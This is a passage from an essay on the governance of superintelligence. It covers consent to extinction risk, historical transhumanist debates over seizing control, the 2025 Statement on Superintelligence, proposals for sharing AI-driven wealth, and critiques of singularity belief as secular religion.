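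No one can opt out of the risk from superintelligence. People who live near a dangerous factory can sometimes move away, and a patient can refuse an operation. Bostrom's comparison between superintelligence and risky surgery is weak on this point, because building superintelligence would expose everyone to the risk, including people who had refused it.

Finally, the victims could not be compensated. People tolerate driving partly because a court can make a careless driver pay. Extinction would leave no one to bring a claim or pay it, and survivors who had permanently lost power to a machine, or to its owners, would have no way to enforce one.

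The problem is older than AI, because nuclear weapons have the same features. Governments built them without asking the rest of the world, but that precedent gives nobody the right to impose such a risk again.

### Whether the "good guys" should seize control

In September 1999, members of the Extropians list argued about who should hold dangerous technology, mostly without considering whether anyone should ask the public. They were discussing "Transtopian" principles in which den Otter, a list member, proposed monitoring research on conscious AI and curbing it if necessary. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Principle of Nonsuppression*, replied that people with rival projects might sabotage one another until something killed them all. He added that suppression might force AI projects to work in secret, without "public supervision and error correction".

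Den Otter did not plan to rely on the law either. He expected to break or evade inconvenient rules, and remarked sarcastically, "like we were waiting for the government's blessing in the first place." But he thought stopping the spread of nuclear weapons had been a great idea.

Yudkowsky agreed about nuclear weapons, but distinguished between creating a technology and letting it spread. He opposed suppressing research, but once the company Zyvex had working nanotechnology, he would be "fully in favor of their immediately conquering the world" to keep it from everyone else. He thought the same should have happened with nuclear weapons. He wrote that if the "good guys" refused to conquer the world whenever someone developed a powerful new weapon, a bad guy would eventually do so first.

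The passage is about nanotechnology, though people sometimes connect it with AI. In a later message Yudkowsky explained that he wanted AI, with no need for global surveillance, and that he wanted power based on nanotechnology only to stop others using it. He argued that people can usually unite against someone who starts a fight, but the first person to attack with nanotechnology might wipe out all the others. Whoever had it first was therefore responsible for preventing its spread "by any means necessary". He doubted that this would work in practice, because the first owner would probably lack the software to use it fully. He expected a disastrous arms race instead.

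A chip-industry employee who signed as Mark replied that nothing about the future scared him more than "control freaks" who wanted to take over the world to protect themselves from bad guys. He thought it absurd to expect death machines and superintelligent AI within days of a breakthrough, because software was so far behind hardware. Den Otter doubted that the United States, having used up its few atomic bombs, could have conquered the Soviet Union in 1945. He would not have trusted the United States with absolute power anyway, and he asked what kind of dictatorship Yudkowsky was proposing.

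The plan's main weakness is that everyone outside the first group would have to accept that group's own judgement that it was good, and could not remove it if the judgement was wrong or if power changed the group. The plan also depends on speed, so the group would act before anyone could object. Yudkowsky wrote that "the faster nanotechnology runs, the less risk there is", presumably because a quick winner could act before rivals caught up.

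### A war over whether to build

The AI researcher Hugo de Garis thought the lack of agreement might lead to war. In *What If AI Succeeds?* (1989) he called for a world conference on whether to build "artilects", his word for artificial intellects far beyond human level. His ideas had reached the extropians by August 1997, when Hal Finney's *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* described an interview de Garis had given to *Wired*.

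In his 2008 paper *The Artilect War*, De Garis predicted that humanity would split into "Cosmists", who want to build artilects, "Terrans", who want to stop them, and "Cyborgs", who want to become artilects themselves. In his scenario, the Terrans object that they have not consented to the risk. They call the Cosmists "supremely selfish" for risking the Terrans' lives as well as their own. The Terrans also know that they will be unable to resist once artilects exist, so they decide to kill the Cosmists and Cyborgs before then. The Cosmists expect this and arm themselves.

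He predicted billions of deaths by extending a graph of deaths in major wars, which rose from one million in the Napoleonic Wars to 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. Three wars are very weak evidence for the death toll of a fourth, particularly because no war since 1945 has killed as many people as the Second World War.

The Terrans' reasoning also fails by its own standard. A bystander may stop the man with the revolver because the threat is immediate and there is no gentler way to prevent it, but people who fear superintelligence can still use elections, courts and treaties. A war would also be imposed on people who had not agreed to it, just as artilects would be. De Garis forecasts that it would kill billions, more than the 800 million expected deaths from a 10% risk of extinction, although it might leave survivors to rebuild.

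### Hughes's case for public control

The sociologist James Hughes, a transhumanist who directed the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, wanted democratic governments to decide whether to accept the risk. In *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, a talk at the Singularity Summit, Hughes (2007) suggested treating intelligent systems according to how dangerous they were. He argued that a mind able to understand and obey a citizen's duties should be able to own property and vote, but that anyone who wanted abilities as dangerous as a car or a gun should need a licence. Accountable democratic institutions should control the AI equivalents of bombs, he said, and governments might have to ban some technology outright. He also suggested to the audience, which included many singularitarians, that delaying the Singularity might sometimes be better than dying.

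He pointed out that governments had already started to regulate dangerous software. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, about 40 countries agreed to restrict trade in supercomputers and certain kinds of software, including cryptography. He thought people worried about AI should be talking to the officials who made such agreements instead of relying on "three guys in their shorts" in a computer lab.

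*Problems of Transhumanism* (Hughes, 2010) criticized transhumanists who had lost patience with democracy. In surveys of the World Transhumanist Association in 2005 and 2007, a third of respondents would not agree that multi-party democracy with civil liberties was the best existing political system. Hughes compared the hope for a benevolent machine ruler to the Enlightenment's hope for enlightened despots such as Frederick II of Prussia, who abolished serfdom and promoted religious tolerance. Such rulers claimed to understand their people's needs better than the people did. Hughes expected cognitive enhancement, electronic communication and assistive AI to strengthen democracy by helping ordinary citizens better understand and pursue their own interests.

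The journal The New Atlantis called Hughes a "lukewarm defender" of liberal democracy. He had admitted that enlightened despotism would tempt him if he could convince himself it was the only way forward. But a person can support democracy while knowing it often performs badly.

An advantage of licensing is that elected officials would set the conditions and could revoke a licence. But one country's licence does not authorise anyone to endanger people in other countries. Government ownership is riskier than Hughes's comparison with nuclear weapons suggests, because a government that could replace its soldiers and officials with AI might find it easy to stop holding elections.

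### Whether a forecast of consent is consent

Under Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition, the machine would act on what people would want if they knew and understood more. That would not give it their consent, because consenting is something a person does. If a bank correctly predicts that you would accept a loan, it still cannot charge you interest on one you never took. Doctors do sometimes act on predicted consent, for instance when an unconscious patient needs an emergency operation, because the patient cannot answer and waiting would be dangerous. A doctor who operated on a patient who was awake and had not agreed could not defend herself by saying he would have said yes.

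A more basic problem is that the machine can make its forecast only after someone has built it, so its builders cannot rely on the forecast for permission to build it. Even if the forecast showed that everyone's wiser self approved, the builders would have taken the risk before they knew.

Predicted agreement is also an uncertain basis for authority once the machine exists. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) considers rule by a superintelligence under several theories of political legitimacy. Rawls thought that people should exercise political power in ways they can justify with reasons open to all citizens, which is difficult if the citizens cannot follow the machine's reasoning. Jürgen Habermas requires laws to come from real deliberation, and Thomas Christiano requires institutions to treat people as equals in ways they can recognize. A machine that gave everyone's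 extrapolated wishes equal weight might still fail Christiano's test, because nobody could see that it had done so.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* accepts that AI could help a community discover what its members want, as long as the result is something for them to consider. Making the result binding would be "profoundly disempowering". Citizens who authorise a government can later decide that it was mistaken, but few would feel qualified to overrule a judgement they believed came from a superintelligence.

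Michael Anissimov, a transhumanist whom Hughes quotes, answered the comparison with despots by arguing that power corrupts people for evolutionary reasons and that people could build an AI without selfish motives. That may answer the fear of corruption, but the AI would still be ruling without people's permission. A better defence of Yudkowsky's proposal is that many people want to be asked before others make large decisions about their lives. If that wish survived extrapolation, the machine would have a reason to ask. The forecast would then lead to real consent for whatever the machine did next, but not for its creation.

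### People who would take the gamble

Delay also affects people without their agreement. A woman of seventy with an incurable cancer might accept a 10% risk of death from AI for a good chance of a cure, and a ban would deny her that chance. The calculations for living people show that delay must bring much more safety progress to be worthwhile for the old than for the young.

One reply is that her disease would kill her, whereas a reckless developer would kill people who might otherwise have lived. This justifies a company's choice not to build superintelligence, but it is a weaker justification for a government that forbids a willing company to help a willing patient, because the government is interfering with both.

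A dying patient can consent only to the risk to herself. Some countries let such patients try unapproved drugs, partly because a drug that goes wrong harms nobody else. If she accepts the gamble on superintelligence, she also accepts it for her neighbour's children, which she has no authority to do. Her neighbours have no obvious authority to make her wait for ever either. Hansson recognized that actual consent cannot settle what to do when every option carries a risk and everyone claims a right to avoid the risks that others prefer.

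A fair procedure has to settle the matter, and the people who lose have a claim on the people who win. If a country decides to wait, it could spend far more on care for people who are ill now and on medical research, including research with AI well short of superintelligence. This would not make up for an early death, but it would give something to the people harmed by waiting while they are still alive. People can also reconsider a delay every year, although that does not help anyone who dies before it ends.

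### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be built safely and kept under control, and there was "strong public buy-in". Under the second condition, a machine that experts considered safe would stay banned if the public did not want it.

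The call for a ban on superintelligence drew unusually broad support. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 initial signatories, including the businessman Richard Branson. Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, also signed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* also named Yoshua Bengio. The total later passed 50,000, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* mentions religious leaders and five Nobel laureates among the signatories. But 50,000 people are fewer than one in 100,000 of the world's population, so their signatures cannot authorise a ban, just as a company's investors cannot authorise a launch.

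The Statement leaves open which public has to agree, how large a majority would count as strong, whether a poll, a referendum or a vote in parliament would be enough, and who would certify that both conditions had been met. Short statements attract more supporters partly because they leave out such details. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* fills in some of them with a draft treaty that countries could adopt in stages. It acknowledges that under a ban people would lose the benefits of more capable AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would bear costs. The treaty could also make some kinds of authoritarian rule easier, although its drafters think the present course is riskier.

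The institute also surveyed 2,000 American adults, and a commenter on the forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) quoted the results. Of those surveyed, 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and only 5% supported the current course of fast, unregulated development. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, described the 64% as agreeing with the Statement itself. That slightly overstates the result, because a person can want proof of safety without also wanting a public vote.

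The result is good evidence that most Americans do not support what the companies are doing, but weaker evidence of what they would choose after hearing both sides. The organization that ran the poll was campaigning for a ban, and people readily agree that a dangerous thing should be proven safe first. Asking whether sick people should have to wait for cures might produce a different majority. De Garis used to ask audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they would wipe people out. The audiences usually split about evenly, and never much beyond 60 to 40 either way. People who attend a lecture on godlike machines are not typical of the public, but his question mentioned the machines' godlike abilities as well as the danger.

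Even a perfect poll would only report what people think. To authorise or refuse anything, they need a decision that developers have to obey.

### When there is time to ask

If machines took twenty years to pass from human level to superintelligence, Americans would elect a president about five times in that period, and voters elsewhere would have similar chances to change course. But slow growth may also spread the risk over many small steps. If each of a hundred successive systems carried a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, the total risk would be about 9.5%, yet no single launch might seem dangerous enough to need a vote. People would therefore have to authorise the whole programme and review it regularly.

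A fast takeoff would leave no time for a review. Britain held its referendum on leaving the European Union about six months after Parliament passed the law allowing it. If AI capability doubled every month, a system would become 64 times as capable in that time. A three-month takeoff that started when the law passed would be over before the campaign had properly begun.

People would have to authorise a takeoff before it begins. Afterwards, a superintelligence might be able to persuade them to approve of almost anything, and if they still refused, they might have no way to stop it. But people know least about the machine before the takeoff, so they could not give informed consent to a particular system. They could instead agree on conditions that any system must meet: which tests it has to pass, who can stop the project, how people will share the gains, and when the permission expires unless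 they renew it.

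## Distribution: who gains and who loses

Bostrom suggested in 2003 that making sure everybody gets a significant share of the benefits of superintelligence might be more important than haggling over the exact division. He reasoned that if the benefits are vast, even a tiny share would guarantee someone a very long and very good life. By everybody he meant at least all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures. He also warned that developers might build a machine to serve only themselves or whoever had commissioned it, which could leave most people with nothing.

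### How far a small share would go

The world produces about $14,000 of goods and services per person each year. Suppose output grows 1,000-fold and one woman receives only a tenth of an equal share. She would still have 100 times today's average income, or $1.4 million a year. Doubling her share would do much less good than giving the same amount to someone who had nothing, which supports Bostrom's priority.

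But the calculation assumes that money will buy roughly what it buys now. That is plausible for medicines and software, which machines could produce in enormous quantities, but not for land with a sea view, because its supply is fixed. How much of this land the woman can buy depends on her share of the economy, not on the economy's size. If total spending grows 1,000-fold and people spend the same proportion of it on such land, the price also rises about 1,000-fold. Her income has risen only 100-fold, so she can afford a tenth as much of the land as an average person can today.

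*Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) imagines an economy that grows astronomically, perhaps mostly online, while environmental limits and competing uses keep food scarce. A small share of that economy might not be enough to live on. Pueyo points to the part biofuels played in recent famines, when drivers in effect outbid hungry people for crops. This outcome is uncertain, since a superintelligence might also find ways to grow far more food, but the possibility is a reason for any guaranteed minimum share of the economy to include necessities as well as money.

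Political influence is also in limited supply. Someone a million times as rich as the woman could buy far more lobbying and advertising, and might use the resulting influence to reduce her share. Her $1.4 million is secure only if somebody will enforce her claim to it.

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, took the argument about small shares much further. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) Someone who owned ten solar systems instead of 1,000 galaxies could still satisfy most personal wants. If a slightly generous owner of 1,000 galaxies gave away 0.1% of them, everyone now alive could have ten solar systems. But he doubted that people should rely on this. Others might have a claim to the galaxies, generous people might behave differently after such a change, and some people want more than their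 rivals have, which growth cannot give everyone. A distant prospect of galaxies might also do little to calm a government considering desperate measures to get ahead.

### Falling wages and rising profits

Most people now get their income by working. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson explained why that might stop. A machine can replace a worker at one task while making other people's tasks more valuable. Mass-produced cars, for example, lowered the pay of saddle makers and stable hands but raised the pay of machinists and designers. So far the second effect has usually been larger, and automation has raised most workers' incomes.

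Hanson pictured the tasks that people do best as land and the tasks that machines do best as a rising sea. So far, machines have overtaken people at a few tasks at a time. But if machines become nearly as capable as people at most things, a small further improvement would let them overtake people in a huge number of jobs at once. Wages might still rise in the few remaining jobs, such as entertaining rich people who want human performers. If machines became better at those jobs too, most people could not live on what they earned. Wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries, but most income would then go to people who owned land or the businesses that build, maintain and supply machines.

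The machines might not gain either. Hanson thought the first human-level machines would probably be emulations, computer models of particular human brains, and might be conscious. Because copying them would be cheap, their numbers would grow even faster than the economy, and their wages would fall to little more than the cost of space, power and spare parts. Investors would copy the most productive minds, which might be the most docile.

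If these copies count as people, they are among the losers. Including them also changes the calculation about small shares. If 8 billion humans and a trillion machine minds divided 1,000 times today's output equally, each would get about eight times today's average income. With 100 trillion machine minds, each would get less than a tenth of today's average income.

### Taxes that arrive too late

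Hanson based his estimate of future growth on two earlier jumps. The human economy grew about 250 times as fast after farming began as before, and about 60 times as fast again after the Industrial Revolution. It now doubles roughly every 15 years, and he estimated that another jump of similar size would make it double every week to month. The estimate is loose, because dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months, and two jumps are a very small sample.

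If output doubled every month, it would grow about 4,000-fold between one yearly budget and the next. Suppose a company's profits grow in step with the economy, and the government taxes them at 50% but collects the tax a year later. The table compares each payment with the company's profits when it pays.

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Tax as a share of current profits |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 5% | 48% |
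| 1 year | 2-fold | 25% |
| 3 months | 16-fold | 3% |
| 1 month | about 4,000-fold | 0.01% |

The company has paid its taxes in full, but at the fastest growth rate the taxes hardly affect it. The government could avoid the delay by taking its half as the company earns the money, but only if legislators had passed the law in advance. If they spent a year designing a tax after growth took off, the first 4,000-fold increase would go to whoever already owned the machines. Payments to citizens would also have to be a percentage of output, because a fixed sum would soon be a tiny share of it. Yearly budgets might be good enough for a surge like the one More describes.

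Legislators could have some warning. If the change were about as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, after adjusting for the faster growth, Hanson expected the economy to be doubling annually within three years of the first clear departure from normal. It might grow a million-fold in the next two years. Legislators would have to act during the first three years, when many might still think they were seeing an ordinary boom.

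Shareholders would not have this problem. If shares kept pace with an economy that doubled every month, $1,000 would become about $4 million in a year. Hanson concluded that any small part of this wealth should let a person live comfortably somewhere. But a 4,000-fold increase would not help someone who starts with nothing, so initial ownership matters more when growth is fast.

### An elite of enhanced people

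Abilities could become as unequal as wealth. In a 1993 essay, Vinge warned that amplifying the intelligence of individual humans would create "a rather sinister elite", a point he credited in another version to an informal reviewer. He also expected automation to leave truly productive work to an ever smaller and more elite part of humanity.

An elite's enhanced intelligence would be harder to redistribute than its wealth, because a government cannot transfer half of somebody's intelligence to other people as it can with shares. It could pay for everyone to have the same enhancement, as some countries do with vaccines, but by then the first users might have moved on to a better one. Vinge noted that losers today often copy the winners' tricks and join their enterprises. Whether that would continue depends on whether technology spreads faster than it improves, a question Sandberg raised.

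### Hughes's case for a basic income

Hughes thought everyone should receive an income whether or not they worked, and he objected to relying on the stock market to provide it. In *Getting Paid in Our Jobless Future*, Hughes (2003) mocked Hanson's advice to buy shares and live off the dividends. Hanson had conceded that if some people lost out to uploads (another name for emulations), politicians would do better to tax the uploads and compensate those people than to ban the technology.

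The idea of a guaranteed income is much older than the debate about superintelligence. In 1964, 34 left-wing intellectuals wrote to President Johnson that automation was breaking the link between jobs and incomes, and that every family should have an adequate income as a right. The roboticist Hans Moravec later suggested gradually lowering the retirement age until people received a pension from birth. Hughes also described a plan by the entrepreneur Marshall Brain to pay every American adult $25,000 a year, partly from a national fund that would own shares. Alaska already paid its residents about $1,500 a year from a fund built on oil money.

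Hughes (2014) calculated that combining Social Security, unemployment and disability insurance, food stamps and similar benefits in the United States would provide only about $5,000 per adult toward a basic income. The rest would have to come from much higher taxes on wealth and consumption and from public ownership. Income tax would not be enough, because automation would shrink the wages it depends on. He expected the alternatives to fail. For instance, laws that protect human jobs make goods more expensive and often worse, and he thought voters would eventually stop supporting them.

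In a poll that Hughes cited, 35% of Americans favoured extending Social Security to everyone as a basic income, while 54% opposed it. Other critics thought that such payments would damage the social fabric and leave people without a purpose. Hughes answered that universal health care had strengthened solidarity in most of the countries that adopted it. This is a fair reply to the concern about the social fabric, but it does not address the concern about purpose.

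A national basic income also covers only the people of one country. If American companies owned most of the machines, a payment to every American would not help a factory worker in Vietnam who had lost their job to the machines.

### Pueyo's argument that owners could lose too

Hughes had a practical argument for redistribution as well as a moral one. He wrote in 2003 that growth cannot last long if nobody can buy anything, so capitalists should want people to have money. Pueyo's thought experiment suggests this may be wrong, because companies could buy from one another and the economy could keep growing without any human customers.

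Pueyo assumed that engineers had solved the problem of giving machines the right goals, but that governments left markets almost entirely alone. Companies that reinvest more tend to grow faster and displace the others. What a company has left to reinvest is roughly:

output − wages − payments to owners − depreciation − taxes

Competition therefore favours companies that spend as little as possible on workers, taxes and owners. They pay workers the minimum or replace them with machines, and press governments for lower taxes. Payments to owners are also a cost, so companies that pay no dividends, or are owned only by other companies, outgrow the rest. Machines eventually replace the senior managers as well.

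Faster growth would strengthen this pressure. Suppose two companies start at the same size. One reinvests everything and grows by 10% a year, while the other pays a tenth of its earnings to its owners and grows by 9%. After twenty years, the first is about 1.2 times as large as the second. If the rates are 100% and 90%, it is about 2.8 times as large. But the second company has still survived, and its owners have received an income throughout. Shareholders can also replace directors who never pay them, and governments can tax every company in their territory. Pueyo's extreme result depends on nobody using these powers, although he gave reasons to think they would weaken as governments and people came to depend on the machines.

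His remedy was degrowth, which means shrinking the economy's use of energy and materials while sharing wealth more equally. He wanted democracies to control markets, and wanted customers and governments to favour companies with good social and environmental records. He hoped some rich people would support this, since they would be in danger too. The proposal would at least slow the competition that worried him. But a country that tried it alone could fall behind the others, so degrowth needs the same kind of international agreement as a pause in AI development.

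### Five ways to share the gains

Most other proposals accept rapid growth and try to give people a claim on it.

| Proposal | How people get a share | What triggers payment | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Governments pay everyone regularly | A law | Taxpayers or a public fund | It usually covers one country |
| Windfall Clause | A company gives away part of its profits | Profits above a very high threshold | The company | The company may break its promise |
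| Open global investment | People and governments buy shares | Dividends or rising share prices | Investors, at the start | People without savings cannot buy |
| Public ownership | Governments own companies or shares in them | Profits | Taxpayers or former owners | Governments may gain too much power |
| Capital taxation | Governments tax wealth and spend the money on citizens | Wealth above a threshold | Owners | Owners may move their wealth abroad |

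Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause in a 2020 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. An AI company would promise, long before it owed anything, to give away part of any extremely large profits. The promise costs little while such profits seem unlikely, so a company might make it to help its reputation.

Suppose a company promises to give away 20% of any profits above 1% of world output. The threshold today would be about $1.1 trillion a year, several times the largest annual profit any company has made. A company whose profits reached 10% of world output would owe 1.8% of that output, or about $250 for each person alive. If the world economy had grown 1,000-fold, the same rule would yield $250,000 each. But if ten companies each made 0.9% of world output, none of them would owe anything. A court would also have to enforce the promise against a company that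 might by then be more powerful than most governments.

In Bostrom's 2025 model, AI companies would sell shares to people, funds and governments around the world, including rivals of the country that hosts them, and would work under safety rules set by the host country. Some shares might carry one vote and others ten or 1,000. A company could put some of its data centres in other countries to discourage the host from seizing it. Introducing the proposal online, Bostrom called it "basically the status quo", since anyone can already buy shares in several of the companies.

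He argued that this would be more equal than an American government project. He measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. He estimated that it is about 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. If all Americans had equal stakes in a national project and foreigners had none, it would be about 0.96, because Americans are 4.2% of the world's population.

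In 2003 Bostrom cared most about whether everybody got something. The Gini coefficient does not measure that, so it is the wrong test by his own earlier standard. People too poor to buy shares would get nothing directly from either plan. Bostrom suggests that charities, religious organizations and national funds could buy shares for them, and that governments could share tax revenue. His model meets the 2003 standard only if enough of these institutions act before the shares become too expensive.

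*Open global investment comparisons and critique* reports other objections, including that governments might break a promise never to seize the companies and that China restricts foreign investment. The researcher Wei Dai argued that the model would reward company leaders and early investors for increasing the risk of extinction. Bostrom answered that societies do not currently tax people for increasing this risk, and that it might be bad to punish them afterwards for following existing incentives. He would accept higher taxes, though not rates near 100%. His answer gives the people who bore the risk no special claim on the profits, which many of them would consider unfair.

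Public ownership can mean holding shares in companies or developing AI directly. A government that owns 10% of many companies through a fund receives money automatically as they grow, without needing a new tax or having to run them. If it develops the AI itself, it also controls the machines. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively prefers a project run by several countries. Compared with regulated private companies, such a project could reduce racing and leave more time to deal with dangers, but it would also concentrate power. An existing fund would suit a fast takeoff better than an international project that took years to negotiate.

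### Taxing capital

A wealth tax was the most debated proposal in 2026. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) revisits Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to keep growing because rich people save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel thought he was wrong about the past, because extra machines were worth little without workers to use them, so adding machines raised wages. If machines no longer need workers, this limit on inequality disappears. Patel described the likely result as the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors "controlling all the galaxies".

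Suppose two people start with equal fortunes, and one reinvests everything while the other spends half the return. If capital earns 10% a year, the saver is 1.6 times as rich as the spender after ten years. If it earns 100%, the saver is about 18 times as rich. A progressive tax can slow this divergence by taking a larger percentage from larger fortunes. Trammell and Patel wanted a global tax of this kind, which they called "essentially the only way to prevent inequality from growing extreme". If only one country imposed it, investors could build their data centres elsewhere.

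Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) replied that the debate mixed up several questions, including how easily machines can replace workers, how quickly equipment wears out, and who really pays a tax on capital. The answer to the last question depends on whether automation is complete. Today a tax that discourages investment can lower wages, because workers have fewer machines to work with. That objection disappears if nobody earns a wage. But if people still do a tenth of the work, and machines cannot take it over, their wages might rise a great deal, which would reduce the need for the tax. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that economic arguments about AI often leave such assumptions unstated.

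Governments and companies were further from agreeing on how to share the gains than on safety. A global tax would need much more cooperation than the White House accord of September 2026 or the new dialogue between the United States and China.

### Whether ownership would protect people

All these plans except degrowth assume that people can keep what they legally own even if machines do all the work. But keeping their property may not preserve their share of wealth and power. Before the Industrial Revolution, European landowners held most of the wealth and dominated politics, but within two centuries they held only a small share of either in most countries. New companies built the factories and railways, and much of the profit went to people who had owned little land. Similarly, people who own today's companies might find that AI systems create and control the important new ones. They might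 also be unable to understand what their own companies' managers are doing, especially if those managers are machines.

A smaller share can still be worth more. Suppose that the economy doubles twenty times, and that the human share falls by a tenth with each doubling. Humans end up with about 12% of an economy about a million times as large, so they are more than 100,000 times as rich as before. Many landowning families also stayed comfortable after they lost their dominance.

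This reply assumes the courts still work. Vinge recalled a remark by the engineer Eric Drexler that governments with sufficiently advanced technology might decide they no longer needed citizens. Rulers have usually needed people to work, fight and pay taxes, which gave them a reason to respect some of those people's rights. A government with automated factories and soldiers could seize its citizens' shares without losing anything it needed.

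Bostrom replies that property law is well established, and that wide ownership would give powerful people in many countries a reason to defend it. Hanson likewise thought that machines well integrated into the economy would be unlikely to exterminate people. Modern societies also protect many people who produce nothing, such as pensioners, but pensioners can vote, and most younger voters expect to grow old. People who lived on dividends from machines could count on similar protection only if elected governments still controlled the police and the army.

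## Whether belief in the singularity is a secular faith

The arguments about control, consent and distribution all treat rapid growth in machine intelligence as a serious possibility. Some critics think people who expect it are expressing a religious hope in technical language. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) mentions the mocking name "the rapture of the geeks", which alludes to the belief of some Christians that God will lift the faithful out of the world before its final disasters.

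Critics who compare belief in the singularity to religion make several different complaints. Some say that believers call the future unknowable and then stop thinking about it. Others say that the belief repeats old religious patterns, or that it does harm by drawing attention and power away from present problems. Each complaint needs its own evidence, because a belief with religious roots can still be true, and a true belief can still do harm.

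### Calling the future unknowable

In the 1998 symposium, Damien Broderick reported Sandberg's view that "singularity" covered three different ideas. The "Transcension" is a change that turns people into something completely different and unknowable. The "Inflexion Point" is the point at which progress stops speeding up and begins to slow. The "Prediction Horizon" is the date after which the world becomes too strange for people today to predict. Sandberg thought the Transcension was the most dangerous idea because it made people feel helpless. Many discussions ended when someone said nobody could predict anything beyond the singularity, much as believers end an inquiry by saying "It is the Will of God".

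Hanson repeated this comparison to Vinge and asked him to rebuke the fans who scolded others for trying to analyse what might come after the singularity. Hanson pointed out that Vinge himself liked to think about it.

As Bostrom pointed out, people who knew nothing about the future would have no reason to try to steer it. But even very little knowledge can give them a reason. Suppose that a carefully designed superintelligence turns out well 51% of the time and a carelessly designed one 49% of the time. The outcome would still be hard to predict, but the designers should take care if the extra effort is small compared with what is at stake.

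Bostrom thought people could know much more than this. Under his "track hypothesis", each plausible goal for a superintelligence leads towards a different final state of the world. For example, a superintelligence that valued only pleasure would gradually rearrange all the matter it could reach to produce as much pleasure as possible. People would therefore forecast the future by listing the values that influential people are likely to hold when someone builds the first superintelligence. He also predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that economics would explain some of the behaviour of competing superintelligences.

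These forecasts depend on the builders making no serious mistake. That is a large assumption, since AI companies now publish detailed descriptions of how they want their systems to behave, but the systems still sometimes behave differently. The prediction about space also depends on the machine pursuing something it can get more of by expanding.

Hanson answered Vinge's goldfish comparison with theories of language and computation, which distinguish sharply between systems that can express only a few kinds of claim and those that can express a very wide range. People already have the wider ability, and groups accomplish things that no single member understands. Damien Sullivan, another contributor, imagined a being that found today's most advanced theorems obvious. He thought a person with enough time could still follow its reasoning, and he called belief in thoughts that humans could never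 understand no more than "religious faith". But eventual understanding offers little protection if a machine acts within minutes and an explanation takes years.

Companies now test new AI systems for particular dangers, and forecasters give probabilities for particular advances. This work would be pointless if the future were entirely unpredictable, so it supports the critics on that point. However, it concerns systems that people can still study, so it doesn't show how much anyone could predict about a world run by superintelligence. Vinge had already weakened his claim in 1998, and a person can expect superintelligence without thinking it makes the future unknowable.

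### Old hopes in a new form

In the same symposium, David Brin placed the singularity in a tradition of "techno-transcendentalism", the hope that knowledge and skill will lift people to a higher state. Others have had the same hope for prayer or moral discipline. The earlier examples he gave of this tradition included Marxism, Freudian psychology, eugenics, nuclear power too cheap to meter, and space colonies. He noticed that such hopes often came with contempt for ordinary society, which does not always treat clever people well.

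Brin nevertheless thought a singularity was very likely. Because the means of mass destruction were spreading so fast, he expected disaster unless people quickly became wiser, and he called the alternative to a singularity "simply too awful to accept". An awful alternative is a reason to hope for a singularity but not to expect one, and Brin's argument is an example of how easily people can mistake hope for evidence.

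Hughes (2002), in *The Politics of Transhumanism*, developed the comparison with religion. He described the singularity as a vision of "techno-Rapture" for alienated and relatively powerless technology enthusiasts. He meant that it resembled millennialism, the belief that a great transformation will soon replace the present order with a far better one. Hughes admitted to such longings himself in January 2002, in a message that Yudkowsky quoted. Over the following decade he distinguished several kinds of millennial believer:

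- **Premillennialists** expect a catastrophe that kills most people and spares a chosen few. Hughes's example was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who said that what people do does not matter because they will be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket".
- **Postmillennialists** think that people have to create the better world through their own hard work. Hughes put Yudkowsky in this group in 2002.
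- **Messianic believers** rely on a saviour. By 2008 Hughes had moved Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute to this group because it hoped to build a friendly machine that would protect humanity from dangerous ones.
- **Apocalyptic believers** mainly expect disaster, as de Garis did.

Yudkowsky changed groups even though he was working on much the same project in both years, which suggests that the categories are rather loose. Hughes could describe that project as either honest labour or "magical thinking".

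Hughes (2008), in *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, argued that these tendencies distort how people judge risks to humanity. People who expect a saviour may underestimate a danger, while those who expect doom may overestimate it or give up. Hughes thought people who knew about these biases would be better able to recognize the real risks.

Hughes connected millennialism with passivity and fanaticism. In 2002 he wrote that the singularity appealed to libertarians because, like the Second Coming, it required no particular collective action. In a 2012 paper he added that most singularitarians thought technology would advance whatever people did. Kurzweil, for example, pointed out that his growth trends had continued through wars, plagues and depressions. Hughes also warned of violence. He cited Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and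 injured 23, and anarchists who attacked nanotechnology researchers and named the Singularity Institute among their targets.

All the attackers Hughes described were opponents of the technology. He was puzzled that so few singularitarians who feared a machine apocalypse did more than give a few dollars to research. He guessed that this was because they had little experience with guns and rarely lived near people who agreed with them. A simpler explanation is that most people who expect a disaster don't think violence would prevent it.

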